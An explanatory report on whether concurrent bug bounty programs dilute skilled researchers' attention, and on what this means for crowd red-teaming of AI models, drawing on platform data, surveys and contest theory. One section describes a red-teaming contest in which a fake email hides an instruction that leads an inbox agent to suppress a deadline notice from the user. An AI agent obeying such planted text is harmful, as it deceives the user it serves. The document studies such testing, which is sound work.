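# Do simultaneous bug bounties dilute skilled attention, and what follows for crowd red-teaming of AI models?

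## What are bug bounties and crowd red-teaming, and what would dilution mean?

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in a stated set of its systems. These outsiders, known as security researchers or ethical hackers, choose which programs to work on and for how long. Some large companies run their own programs, but many others use a platform, a company that hosts many programs for a shared pool of researchers. The two leading platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, began operating in 2012. Bugcrowd had hosted more than 2,400 programs for over 1,000 organizations when Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues studied its records for *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (2022).

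Crowd red-teaming applies the same idea to AI models. A red teamer tries to make a model break its rules, so that someone can measure or fix the weakness. A challenge is a time-limited public contest in which many red teamers do this for prizes, usually against several models and on several tasks. The security company Gray Swan runs the Arena, a platform for these contests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 19 challenges there since September 2024, with 147 models tested and more than $1 million paid in prizes.

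In both bug bounties and crowd red-teaming, many targets share one crowd. A target is whatever the crowd is attacking, either a bounty program's software or one AI model on one task. If the people who can find hard flaws have limited hours, each new target may leave fewer hours for the others. How much harm that does depends a good deal on how a report, or an attempt on a model, becomes a paid finding.

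### The life of a report

Suppose a retailer wants outsiders to test its online shop. It first writes down the scope, which covers the sites and apps researchers may test, the methods they may use, and the kinds of flaw that earn money. It also decides how long the program will run, who may take part, and what range it will pay for each level of severity. Bugcrowd's levels run from P1, a critical flaw, to P5, a weakness the company may choose not to fix.

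A researcher then notices that changing one number in a web address opens another customer's invoice, and submits a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. The report goes to triage, where the platform or the program checks and ranks submissions. On the platform Intigriti, triage staff try to reproduce the flaw and check that it is in scope, according to Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons*. They can close the report immediately or forward it to the company.

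*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) classifies reports on Bugcrowd as rejected, duplicate or unique. The platform or the company rejects a report if nobody can reproduce the flaw, if it is out of scope, or if it is not a security problem. Every other report is valid. A valid report is a duplicate if somebody else had already reported the same flaw, and unique otherwise. Normally, only the unique report earns the bounty.

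Two people can do equally good work on the same flaw, but the slower one's report is marked a duplicate and earns little or nothing. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of submissions and attributes them to competition between researchers, who may spend weeks on a flaw before learning that someone else reported it first. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, the label also covers flaws the company already knew about and separate reports that a single repair resolves. A high duplicate rate therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a program is crowded.

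Platforms use points to partly compensate researchers for duplicate reports. On HackerOne, a report that leads to a fix adds seven points to a researcher's reputation score, and a duplicate of such a report adds two. A report with no reproducible issue subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten. On Bugcrowd, points improve a researcher's chance of being invited to a private program.

A public program is open to anyone on the platform, while a private program admits only the researchers it invites. Most programs are now private. Private programs made up 97 percent of Bugcrowd's new programs in 2020, and by 2021 only 12 percent of active programs were public. In the spring of 2019, 57 percent of valid reports to private programs earned money, compared with a little over 20 percent in public ones. A company can also run both kinds at once, as GitHub has done since a flood of AI-generated reports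 (Hale, July 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

The split between public and private programs also limits the evidence. Private programs accounted for as much as 88 percent of yearly program activity on Bugcrowd in the period that Zrahia and colleagues examined, and the earlier studies they review had no access to it. A researcher who seems to leave the public programs may have accepted an invitation to a private one.

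### The life of a red-teaming attempt

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with a scenario in which an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as an email account, checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. The red teamer controls the text of one fake marketing email in that inbox. They must hide an instruction in it that makes the agent mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary, without the user noticing anything odd. Security people call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent and only plants text that the agent will read.

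The red teamer picks a model from a list of made-up names, which the platform shuffles for each participant so that nobody can deliberately target or avoid a famous company's model. The red teamer tries a wording, reads what the agent did, changes the wording and tries again. Each try counts as an attempt. When one seems to have worked, the red teamer submits it for judging. One automatic judge checks whether the agent really took the forbidden action. Another scores the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on points such as concealment, and the reply must score above 7 on each. An attempt that passes both checks is called a break. After removing exact copies, the organizers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. The attack success rate, which is breaks divided by attempts, was about 3.2 percent across all models.

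Other contests give people a larger role in judging. In one at the hacker convention DEF CON, a panel evaluated the submitted flaws, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. In the 2025 contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), automated judges gave the first verdict, and experts from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could hear appeals.

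That 2025 contest paid quite differently from a bounty, in that crowding reduced a red teamer's pay but seldom eliminated it. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, a break counted once for each combination of user, model and forbidden behavior, so the fiftieth person to break a model on a given behavior scored as much for it on the main leaderboard as the first. The organizers awarded half of the $171,800 in prizes by leaderboard rank and put another $45,000 into pools shared across all breaks, so each break earned less as the number of breaks grew. Only $25,800 rewarded being first to break a model on a whole week's set of behaviors.

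Some red-teaming is also invitation-only. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with models stripped of their safeguards, where vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements.

The two activities also differ in purpose. A bounty program is meant to find flaws that the company can fix, while a challenge is also meant to produce a measurement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the inbox contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such events as a way to assess and compare the security of current models. With too little attention, a bounty program misses some flaws, and in a challenge the comparison between models can also be distorted.

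### Two kinds of competition

Writers on bounties use the word "competition" both for researchers competing for a single bounty and for programs competing for researchers. Economists describe the first as a tournament, in which every additional entrant lowers everyone else's chance of being first and the share of valid reports that earn money falls. Dilution is about the second: someone with ten free hours a week who takes up a new program has fewer hours for the old one. In their 2025 paper, Zrahia and colleagues note that organizations probably want the top researchers and compete with other programs for their working hours. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) states the idea as a testable hypothesis, that an existing program receives fewer reports when more new programs launch.

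Confusing crowding with dilution leads to mistakes because they have opposite effects on the number of duplicate reports. Duplicates become more common when too many researchers look for the same flaws, and should become rarer, other things being equal, when researchers leave for other programs. A new program can relieve crowding at an old one, since some of the people who leave would only have reported what others had already found.

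Red-teaming challenges that are open at the same time compete for red teamers, as do the models and tasks within a single challenge. Dziemian and colleagues note that their participants could switch freely between models and scenarios, which made their effort uneven.

### Per-target dilution and total dilution

Skilled attention here means the hours spent on a target by people who can find its hard flaws. Per-target dilution is a drop in the skilled attention or the findings that one target gets because other targets are open at the same time. Total dilution is a drop in the number of distinct findings across all targets because the crowd is split. A company that pays for one program has reason to worry about per-target dilution, while a platform, or a government that wants software in general to be safer, should care more about total dilution.

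A simple piece of accounting keeps the two apart:

**distinct findings = people × hours each × valid reports per hour × share that are not duplicates**

This holds by construction because hours per person is total hours divided by people, valid reports per hour is valid reports divided by total hours, and the last term is distinct findings divided by valid reports, so everything cancels except distinct findings. Zrahia and colleagues (2022) use a shorter version that starts from submissions. Bugcrowd received 21,157 submissions from March to May 2019. About 45 percent were valid, and about 36 percent of the valid ones earned money, which leaves roughly 3,400 distinct flaws.

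Suppose ten researchers each spend ten hours a week on program A. Program B then opens with similar software, and each researcher splits their time equally between the two. B's numbers are the same as A's in the last three rows.

| Situation | People | Hours each on A | Valid reports per hour | Share not duplicates | Distinct findings at A | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
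| B opens, same crowd | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 7 | 14 |
| B opens, same crowd, divided work is slower | 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| B opens and brings 20 newcomers | 30 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 12 | 24 |

In the second row, A's findings drop from ten to seven, but the crowd finds fourteen flaws in total instead of ten. Half of the old effort at A went into duplicates, and some of that effort now finds something new at B. This is per-target dilution without total dilution. Zrahia and colleagues apply similar reasoning to Bugcrowd in the spring of 2020, when a rush of new researchers produced mostly duplicates. They estimate that the same crowd would have found many more distinct flaws with more programs to work on, though this is a projection, not an observed result.

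The third row adds the assumption that people who divide their week never get to know either system well and so find valid flaws at half the old rate. The total now falls too, from ten to eight. Whether splitting the work lowers the total depends on how much it slows people down.

In the last row, B's launch draws in twenty newcomers who also spend time on A, and both programs benefit despite more duplicates. Something similar happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200 percent for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) finds that the increase both redirected the attention of veteran researchers and attracted new top researchers. However, raising pay at an existing program is different from opening a new one, and researchers who come for Google's money may not go on to examine other companies' software.

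A new program could change any of the four terms at an existing one:

- **People.** The number falls if researchers leave altogether, and rises if newcomers look around the platform.
- **Hours each.** This falls for anyone who fits the new program into a fixed week. It holds steady for those who find extra time.
- **Valid reports per hour.** Constant switching, or the loss of the best researchers, pushes it down. It can rise if the people who leave were the ones finding little, or if skills learned on the new target help on the old one.
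- **Share that are not duplicates.** This normally rises as a program empties. In the second row of the table, valid reports at A fall by half, from twenty to ten, while distinct findings fall by only 30 percent. A study that counts all valid reports will therefore overstate the damage.

Hours are hard to measure. The fields that Zrahia and colleagues list for each Bugcrowd submission include the researcher, the date, the verdict and the payment, but not the time spent. When reports to a program drop, we can't tell from such records whether people worked less on it or worked as long and found less. A count of people also doesn't measure their skill. If a program loses its two best researchers and gains twenty beginners, the number of people and the hours they work may well go up while skilled attention goes down, and the only sign of the loss will be hard flaws that nobody reports.

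## How scarce is skilled attention, and have AI tools changed that?

Dilution matters if a small group of researchers finds flaws that everyone else misses. If any competent person could find any flaw, dilution would hardly matter, because a program that lost researchers to a newer one would soon replace them. Payment records from the two large platforms suggest that such a small group exists, although they don't measure skill directly.

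### A few people earn most of the money

On Bugcrowd, 31,754 users sent at least one report between 2012 and mid-2021, and only 17.5 percent of them earned money. These figures come from a 2025 paper by Zrahia and colleagues, which covers more than 480,000 submissions. The top 100 users sent nearly 23 percent of those submissions and earned 44 percent of the rewards, and the top ten earned almost 14 percent of all rewards.

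The top 100 users earned more partly because they submitted more, but each of their submissions also earned, on average, about 2.6 times as much as one from anybody else (dividing each group's share of the money by its share of the submissions). Better access to private programs helped too, since valid reports were much more likely to earn money there and the top users sent only about a fifth of their work to public programs.

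Earnings also exaggerate differences in skill, because the first person to report a flaw normally takes the whole bounty. If a top researcher had taken a month off, someone else might have reported some of the same flaws a week later, and payment records can't show how many would have gone unreported.

HackerOne's numbers are even more lopsided, partly because they start from registered accounts. In early 2020 the company described its community as more than 600,000 individuals. Its co-founder Alex Rice told the trade magazine CSO that 9,650 of them, or 1.6 percent, had filed a valid report in 2019. One person can hold several accounts, and CSO's reporter had opened two and forgotten one. Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive, told the magazine that only a few hundred people had earned more than $100,000 in total on the platform, and that this number had barely changed. She gave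 no data, but her criticism ran against her financial interest, because she still stood to gain from a HackerOne stock offering.

A small number of programs also pays most of the money. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that HackerOne hosts over 1,950 bounty programs and that the top 100 paid out $51 million between July 2024 and June 2025. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts all payouts in that period at $81 million, so about 5 percent of the programs paid 63 percent of the total. A typical new program, with a modest budget, may therefore compete only weakly for top researchers, though another very generous one would compete more strongly.

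### How researchers choose programs

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters in 2019 to list everything that affected their decisions, and condensed the answers into 54 factors. In a second survey, 159 bug hunters rated each factor on a seven-point scale. The team probably recruited most of the 159 by directly messaging people with a public report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd in the first half of 2020. They also interviewed 24 people, for 43 minutes on average.

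Averaging the ratings would assume that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is as large as the step from "very" to "extremely". The team avoided this by using only which of two factors a person rated higher. From these comparisons they estimated a "worth" for each factor, defined so that:

**chance that a researcher prefers factor A to factor B = worth of A ÷ (worth of A + worth of B)**

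These are ten of the fifteen factors in choosing a program:

| Factor | Worth | People who listed it unprompted, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.156 | 28 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 | 36 |
| Reward rules and ranges | 0.117 | 16 |
| Familiar technology | 0.113 | 22 |
| Promise of no legal action | 0.098 | 4 |
| Program's reputation | 0.086 | 15 |
| Chance to learn an unfamiliar technology | 0.064 | 1 |
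| Private or public | 0.048 | 4 |
| Saturation (reports received, or people at work) | 0.047 | 8 |
| Age of the program | 0.023 | 6 |

By the formula, a researcher would rank scope above expected reward 57 percent of the time, and above the program's age 87 percent of the time. Interviewees liked a wide scope because more software should contain more bugs. Age's low ranking is a little surprising, since twelve interviewees preferred newer programs, where they expected more bugs to remain. Six preferred older ones, some because those companies had more practice handling reports.

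One item in the survey by Akgul and colleagues comes close to measuring dilution. It lists being bored with a program or seeing a more interesting one launch as a challenge of bounty work. Its worth was 0.050, against 0.130 for the top-ranked challenge, slow or missing replies from program managers. This looks like weak evidence that new programs pull people away, but the item combines two reasons for leaving, and someone who happily moves to a better program has little reason to rate the move as a challenge.

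The survey also casts doubt on the idea that every researcher has a fixed number of hours to divide. More than half of those in the rating survey spent under ten hours a week on bounties, and only about one in ten spent thirty or more. Yet lack of time ranked low among the challenges, with a worth of 0.043. Some of them could presumably make time for an attractive new program without giving up an old one. But the sample would not have included people too busy to take part in bounties at all.

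### Staying with one program

Researchers have a reason to stay with a system they know well. Fifteen of the interviewees preferred technology they already knew, mostly because they found bugs in it more easily. One favored a program with modest payouts, explaining that "you actually submit more bugs because you know it better".

Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, looked for this habit in 124,172 publicly listed HackerOne reports from 2014 to 2021. For each researcher with at least two reports in a year, he divided the number of reports by the number of organizations that received them. The average rose from between two and three in the early years to nearly four by 2020 and 2021. Wachs interprets this as growing specialization. The ratio would also rise if researchers kept all their programs and sent more reports to each, so it doesn't prove that they narrowed their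 choice. The public listings covered only about a fifth of the platform's reports.

Wachs then mapped which organizations shared researchers in 2020. Cryptocurrency firms clustered together, as did open-source projects and pornographic websites. A new cryptocurrency program therefore probably competes mainly with other cryptocurrency programs, so the number of new programs on a platform is a crude measure of the competition each one faces.

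Researchers who return to a program seem to be more valuable to it than those who don't. In an analysis from around 2016, HackerOne found that an average program had 16 participants a month, six of them returning. Returning researchers produced most of the resolved reports and earned an even larger share of the bounties. The average payment also rose as the same person sent more valid reports to the same program. HackerOne attributes this to growing familiarity with the software, which is plausible, but people who find little tend to leave, so those who sent many reports may have been better from the start. Either way, a program with six regulars loses a lot if one of them leaves.

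### The flood of AI-written reports

Most of this evidence dates from before researchers commonly used AI tools. In a survey HackerOne published in October 2025, 70 percent of researchers said they used AI tools in their work. Wordfence, which pays for flaws in WordPress software, asks researchers whether AI helped them. Its *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) shows that the share of reports with a yes answer rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent the following spring.

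At first, many programs noticed mainly the junk reports written with AI. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, had run a bounty since 2019. In July 2025, curl's maintainer wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) that the project was getting about two security reports a week. Around 20 percent were AI-generated junk, and only 5 percent described genuine vulnerabilities. He also complained about bad reports from humans, which he often suspected were AI-generated too.

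LWN reports that Stenberg added a form asking people to declare any AI use, but they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), he began taking reports through HackerOne again after a month, without paying for them.

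Other programs limited the reports they would accept. The Node.js project received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its team could handle, and now limits submissions from people without a record of valid reports. Apple capped the number of reports each researcher can have open (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program. Google said many of the automated submissions were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

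GitHub's changes of July 2026 are better evidence of what companies still consider scarce. GitHub (2026) made its invitation-only program permanent, with rewards of $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for medium, $20,000 for high and at least $30,000 for critical. The public program now pays $250, $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000 for the same four levels. Before the change, a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public program, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). One critical finding or seven low-severity ones qualify a researcher for the higher rates. Newcomers to the public program can make up to four submissions while they build a record.

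GitHub therefore pays proven researchers three to four times as much as strangers for a flaw of the same severity. It would have little reason to do so if good reports had become easy to get. Part of the premium presumably reflects the time GitHub saves, since proven researchers' reports take less checking.

### What AI agents can find

By the spring of 2026, the complaints from curl had changed. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16 percent were confirmed vulnerabilities, matching or slightly beating the 2024 rate. Ending the bounty may have driven away people hoping for quick money, but that can't be the whole explanation, since developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

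*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, found a similar pattern for ordinary bugs in 120,918 reports to 101 open-source projects. AI involvement was detectable in 0.7 percent of the reports in 2024 and 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Among the AI-assisted reports that maintainers ruled on, the share confirmed as real bugs rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. But maintainers still rejected 23.5 percent of the AI-generated reproducers (the steps or code that should trigger the bug), compared with 5.1 percent of the others.

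These reports mix human and machine work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000, asked for at least ten hours of work, and scored each valid flaw for technical difficulty and severity. In the team's own agent, ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate module checks findings before submission.

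The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second, ahead of nine of the ten people. Nine of the eleven flaws it submitted in its first ten hours were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. However, eight of the ten people made no invalid submissions, while only 55 percent of the weaker version's submissions were valid. The top-placed human also scored higher than the agent on technical difficulty, 67 to 41, although only one other person beat the agent on that measure.

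The test covered a single network, and several of the researchers are affiliated with Gray Swan, which sells AI security. The models inside ARTEMIS are also well over a year old, so the result probably understates what agents can do now. Mozilla has since used Anthropic's much newer Mythos model on Firefox. Mozilla wrote that it had seen no bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", in a passage a reader quotes beneath Stenberg's post. Mozilla meant this as reassurance that the supply of bugs is finite, but it also implies that elite-level work no longer requires an elite researcher's time.

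An extra person may still add more new findings than an extra AI agent. In the university test, most participants found the same two flaws, but nearly all of the other 47 were found by only one or two people. The ten professionals each searched differently, whereas researchers running the same model on the same code may well find many of the same flaws. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's AI-assisted reports. If that is typical, a program that lost some AI-assisted researchers to another program would miss fewer flaws than their number of reports suggests, but losing someone with unusual methods would do as much harm as before.

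### Has the shortage moved to triage?

Many people in the field now say that flaws are easy to find but hard to check. One reason, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), is that AI lets anyone produce a well-written report, which used to be a fair sign of careful work. Reviewers can't rely on the writing, so they must run the supplied code or retrace the attack. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes this work as still largely manual.

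Figures on the volume and quality of reports partly support the claim:

| Where | When | Reports received | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| curl | Spring 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% in April |
| Bugcrowd | Three weeks in March 2026 | More than quadrupled | Most were false or low quality |
| HackerOne | Spring 2026 | Up 76% on a year earlier | About 25%, unchanged |

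The later curl volume comes from a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes, the Bugcrowd figures come from Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, and the last row comes from a HackerOne press release (2026).

In early 2025, curl received roughly one report of a real vulnerability every ten weeks. A year later it received about one a week, in line with Stenberg's April forecast of close to 50 for the year. Total reports had more than tripled, and those that were not vulnerabilities had tripled to around six a week. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and that the flood of reports continued. By autumn he had 22 vulnerabilities pending for a single release (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). For curl, then, flaws have become much less scarce, and the limit is the time of the few people who can judge and fix them.

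HackerOne's figures are harder to interpret. Its *Security Research Report* (HackerOne, 2026) counts 92,194 valid reports from July 2025 to June 2026, about 9 percent more than the 84,900 of the year before. If submissions rose by 76 percent and the genuine share stayed at a quarter, valid reports should also have risen by about 76 percent. The two documents may define a valid finding differently, or the 76 percent may describe a spring peak that a full year smooths out. Many genuine reports may also have been still waiting for someone to check them, as would happen if triage were a bottleneck. The published totals don't show which explanation is correct.

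The same report suggests that much of the delay comes after triage. The number of bug reports accepted as valid but still open grew by 131 percent between 2024 and 2026, even though companies cut the average time to fix a flaw from 135 days to 62. Checking also takes time, an average of 30 hours for a critical finding by security leaders' estimates. HackerOne sells services for both validating and fixing flaws, so it benefits from drawing attention to either problem.

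Whether simultaneous programs dilute reviewers' attention depends on who employs the reviewers. A company's own security engineers don't leave when another company opens a program. But a platform's triage staff serve many programs, so many junk reports at one could delay genuine reports at the others. None of the published figures measure this dilution of reviewers rather than researchers. Even before the flood of junk reports began, researchers surveyed by Akgul and colleagues found slow replies their biggest challenge. A program with a long queue could therefore lose its best researchers even if no rival program had opened.

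## When does splitting a crowd reduce what it finds?

Whether a second program lowers the number of flaws a crowd finds depends largely on how hard the flaws are to find. Some are easy enough that many researchers report the same ones, while others take an expert weeks to find. Dividing researchers' effort affects the two kinds differently, as an example with invented numbers shows.

### When many people find the same flaws

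Suppose a target contains 50 flaws, and each researcher who examines it has a 10 percent chance of finding any given one, whatever the others do. Each flaw escapes one researcher with probability 0.9 and escapes n researchers with probability 0.9ⁿ, so on average:

**distinct flaws found = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)**

Twenty researchers find about 44 of the 50 flaws. If a second target of the same kind opens and ten of the researchers move to it, each group finds about 33 flaws, for a total of about 65. Splitting the crowd therefore raises the total by almost half, even though researchers find a quarter fewer flaws in the first target.

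Splitting the crowd finds more flaws because fewer reports are duplicates. Each of the twenty researchers finds five flaws on average, so the crowd sends about 100 valid reports either way. When everyone works on one target, 56 of those reports are duplicates, compared with 35 after the split. The twentieth person at the first target adds less than one new flaw, while the first person at the new target adds five. The result is the same if all twenty people give half their time to each target, as long as they find flaws at a steady rate from the first hour.

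The size of the effect depends on how hard the flaws are to find:

| Chance that one researcher finds a given flaw | Twenty people at one target | Ten people at each of two targets | Both targets together | Change at the first target | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50.0 | 48.6 | 97.2 | −3% | +95% |
| 10% | 43.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | −26% | +48% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 4.8 | 9.6 | −47% | +5% |

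In this model, splitting the crowd never lowers the total found. But as flaws get harder to find, the first target's loss approaches half of what the full crowd would have found there, because searchers duplicate little of each other's work.

Real targets probably contain a mixture. In the university network test, most flaws turned up in just one or two people's results. If each person had a 10 percent chance of finding a given flaw, this would be true of 89 percent of the flaws found by a group of ten, which roughly matches the test. A lower chance would also fit, because nobody knows how many flaws the whole group missed. The model also assumes that people search independently, which users of the same AI tool may not do.

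### When one flaw takes a long time

Now suppose each of two targets has one serious flaw, and finding it takes 40 hours of one expert's time. An expert with 60 hours will find one flaw by finishing the first target before starting the second, but will find none by spending 30 hours on each.

Splitting the time evenly reduces what the expert finds only if they have at least 40 hours but fewer than 80. With less than 40 they find nothing however they divide the time, and with 80 they can find both flaws. Within that range, an expert who knew that each flaw took 40 hours to find would never choose the even split. In practice they can't know this, and after 30 fruitless hours they may reasonably conclude that the target is secure and try a newly opened program instead.

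The harm comes from experts dividing their own hours between targets, not from different experts working on different targets. Two experts with 60 hours each would find the same flaw if both worked on the first target, but two flaws if each took a different target. A platform with many experts could therefore open more programs without losing hard findings, provided each expert stayed with a program long enough to make them.

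A fixed 40 hours is an extreme assumption. A researcher may more realistically need 20 hours to learn how a system works and then find one flaw every ten hours. Sixty hours on one system would then produce four flaws, but 30 hours on each of two systems would produce only two. If the systems were similar enough that learning the second took just five hours, the same split would produce about three and a half. Bug hunters' preference for familiar technology suggests that new systems commonly take some time to learn.

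Splitting a crowd across more targets generally increases the total number of flaws found if each extra hour on a target yields fewer flaws than the last, and reduces it if each extra hour yields more. Both can happen with the same software, because easy flaws run out quickly while hard ones take long study to find. A new bounty program could therefore increase the number of flaws a crowd finds but reduce the number of serious ones, and a count of valid reports would show only the increase.

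### How many newcomers would make up the loss?

A new program may also bring new people to the platform. In the example with 50 flaws, it takes the equivalent of 20 full-time researchers to find 44 flaws in the first target. If everyone divides their time equally between two targets, and newcomers are as good as veterans, the pool has to grow from 20 to 40 people to keep finding that many in the first. With three targets, it has to reach 60.

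If newcomers mostly work on the program that attracted them, it takes more of them to replace the work the first target lost. Replacing ten people's worth of work takes 20 newcomers if they spend half their time on the first target, or 40 if they spend a quarter. Newcomers who never work on the first target don't replace any of the lost work, however many of them join.

The newcomers' skill matters just as much. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding each flaw instead of 10 percent, about 41 of them have to join instead of 20. If only an expert can find a flaw, no number of beginners can make up for the experts the first target loses.

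The total, by contrast, rises from 44 to 65 even though nobody new joins the crowd. A platform could therefore truthfully report that its researchers were finding more flaws than ever, even if each customer was receiving fewer.

### Choosing between contests

These examples leave out why researchers choose one bounty over another. Economists have studied that choice with models of contests in which people put in effort and only the best are paid. In an "all-pay" contest, losers can't recover their effort, much like a bounty researcher who spends weeks finding a bug that someone else reported first. In 2009, DiPalantino and Vojnović worked out how people would behave when several all-pay contests with fixed prizes run at once, but they didn't ask what the organizers should do.

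Azmat and Möller (2009), in *Competition among contests*, took up the organizers' side. In the working version of the paper, Azmat and Möller consider two contests with equal budgets and at least three identical players, each of whom can enter only one contest. The organizers choose how to divide their prize money, the players choose a contest, and then they decide how hard to work. For a single prize:

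**chance of winning = own effortʳ ÷ sum of every entrant's effortʳ**

The exponent r measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. When r is zero, everyone has the same chance regardless of effort. As r grows, whoever puts in the most effort becomes almost certain to win.

Players prefer one large prize when luck mostly decides who wins, because they might win it with little work. When effort mostly decides, they expect competing for one prize to take effort worth most of its value, so they prefer several equal prizes, which reduce competition. In the extreme case where the hardest worker always wins, two organizers competing to attract as many of seven players as possible would each offer four equal prizes.

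However, in the cases Azmat and Möller solve, where luck still affects who wins, the contest with the larger first prize gets more total effort even if fewer people enter. A single prize also appeals more to able players. In a three-player example, high-ability players enter the single-prize contest with probability 0.61, and low-ability players with probability 0.23. The theory therefore implies that an organizer who wants many entrants should divide the prize money differently from one who wants experts.

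### When the best avoid each other

That prediction can reverse when able people are common. *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests* (Azmat and Möller, 2018) compares contests that offer a few large prizes with contests that offer more, smaller ones. In its model, effort alone decides who wins, and effort is easier for able players. An able player can expect a net gain only if the contest has fewer able rivals than prizes. Otherwise the able players compete so hard that their effort cancels out their expected winnings.

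Suppose two contests each have 20 entrants, and one offers a single $10,000 prize while the other offers two $5,000 prizes. If able players make up a tenth of the population and spread out evenly, an able entrant has a 14 percent chance of meeting no able rival and a 42 percent chance of meeting at most one. The two-prize contest is therefore three times as likely to leave them a profit, which more than makes up for the smaller prize. In the working version of their paper, Azmat and Möller show that with 20 entrants, most able players choose the two-prize contest once they make up more than 5 percent of the population.

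The top 100 researchers on Bugcrowd were only about 0.3 percent of the people who had ever sent it a report. At that share, the best researchers should go where the rewards are largest. But in a private program that invites proven researchers, strong researchers may well make up more than 5 percent of participants. In that case, according to the theory, each of them has a reason to look for a program with fewer strong rivals.

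Azmat and Möller tested the theory on 35 international marathons from 1986 to 2009. They measured the strength of the competition by the number of East African runners in a race, since those runners dominated the sport. One more East African among the top twenty finishers deterred other elite runners from the next year's race about as much as a $6,250 cut in its prize money would have. They also used rainfall and commodity prices in Kenya and Ethiopia to isolate changes in the number of East African runners that were unrelated to a particular race's appeal.

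This is good evidence that strong competitors avoid each other, but marathon runners have to be selective about which races they enter. Elite men in the data ran about 1.4 marathons a year. A security researcher can try two programs in one day, so the assumption that each person enters only one contest fails badly for bounties.

### When people can enter several contests

*Parallel Innovation Contests* (Körpeoğlu, Korpeoglu and Hafalır, 2020) drops that assumption. Its contestants, called solvers, can divide their effort among any number of contests, up to a limit on the total burden of that effort. The quality of a solution depends on effort and luck, and each organizer uses only the best one it receives. Work on one contest also makes work on the others easier, as when the background reading for one problem helps with the next.

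Adding contests then has two opposite effects. The "scope effect" is the benefit of shared work, and the "scarcity effect" is the drop in effort at each contest once solvers reach their limit. An organizer's profit, the value of the best solution minus the prize, rises with the number of contests up to a point and then falls. Profit peaks at a larger number of contests when luck matters more.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, with 100 solvers, the limit starts to matter at four contests. Until then, each added contest increases the effort solvers put into the existing ones rather than diluting it. Organizers' profit keeps rising until there are eight contests. Under the paper's formulas, each solver's effort per contest falls by about 29 percent between four and eight contests, but the most profitable prize falls by half, so organizers save more on prizes than they lose in quality.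 A company worried about undiscovered flaws would have reason to object to those added contests, because its program gets less attention even while profit is rising.

Körpeoğlu and colleagues also ask whether organizers should let people enter several contests. Limiting each solver to one contest makes them work harder on it, while free entry gives each organizer a wider range of solutions. Free entry is better when quality depends heavily on luck. They give finding software bugs as an example of routine work, for which solvers should enter only one contest. That seems reasonable for bugs that any competent tester would find, but free entry seems better suited to hard security flaws, because different people tend to find different ones.

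Contestants who choose freely may also divide themselves inefficiently among contests. They do so in the model of *Dueling Contests and Platform's Coordinating Role*, where competing firms offer fewer and larger prizes than a single organizer would. When luck largely decides the winners, a platform can improve the outcome by limiting how freely firms set their budgets and by recommending contests to people. When ability matters more, steering people to a better match helps only if the contests are sufficiently related. Otherwise, the platform should let people choose for themselves.

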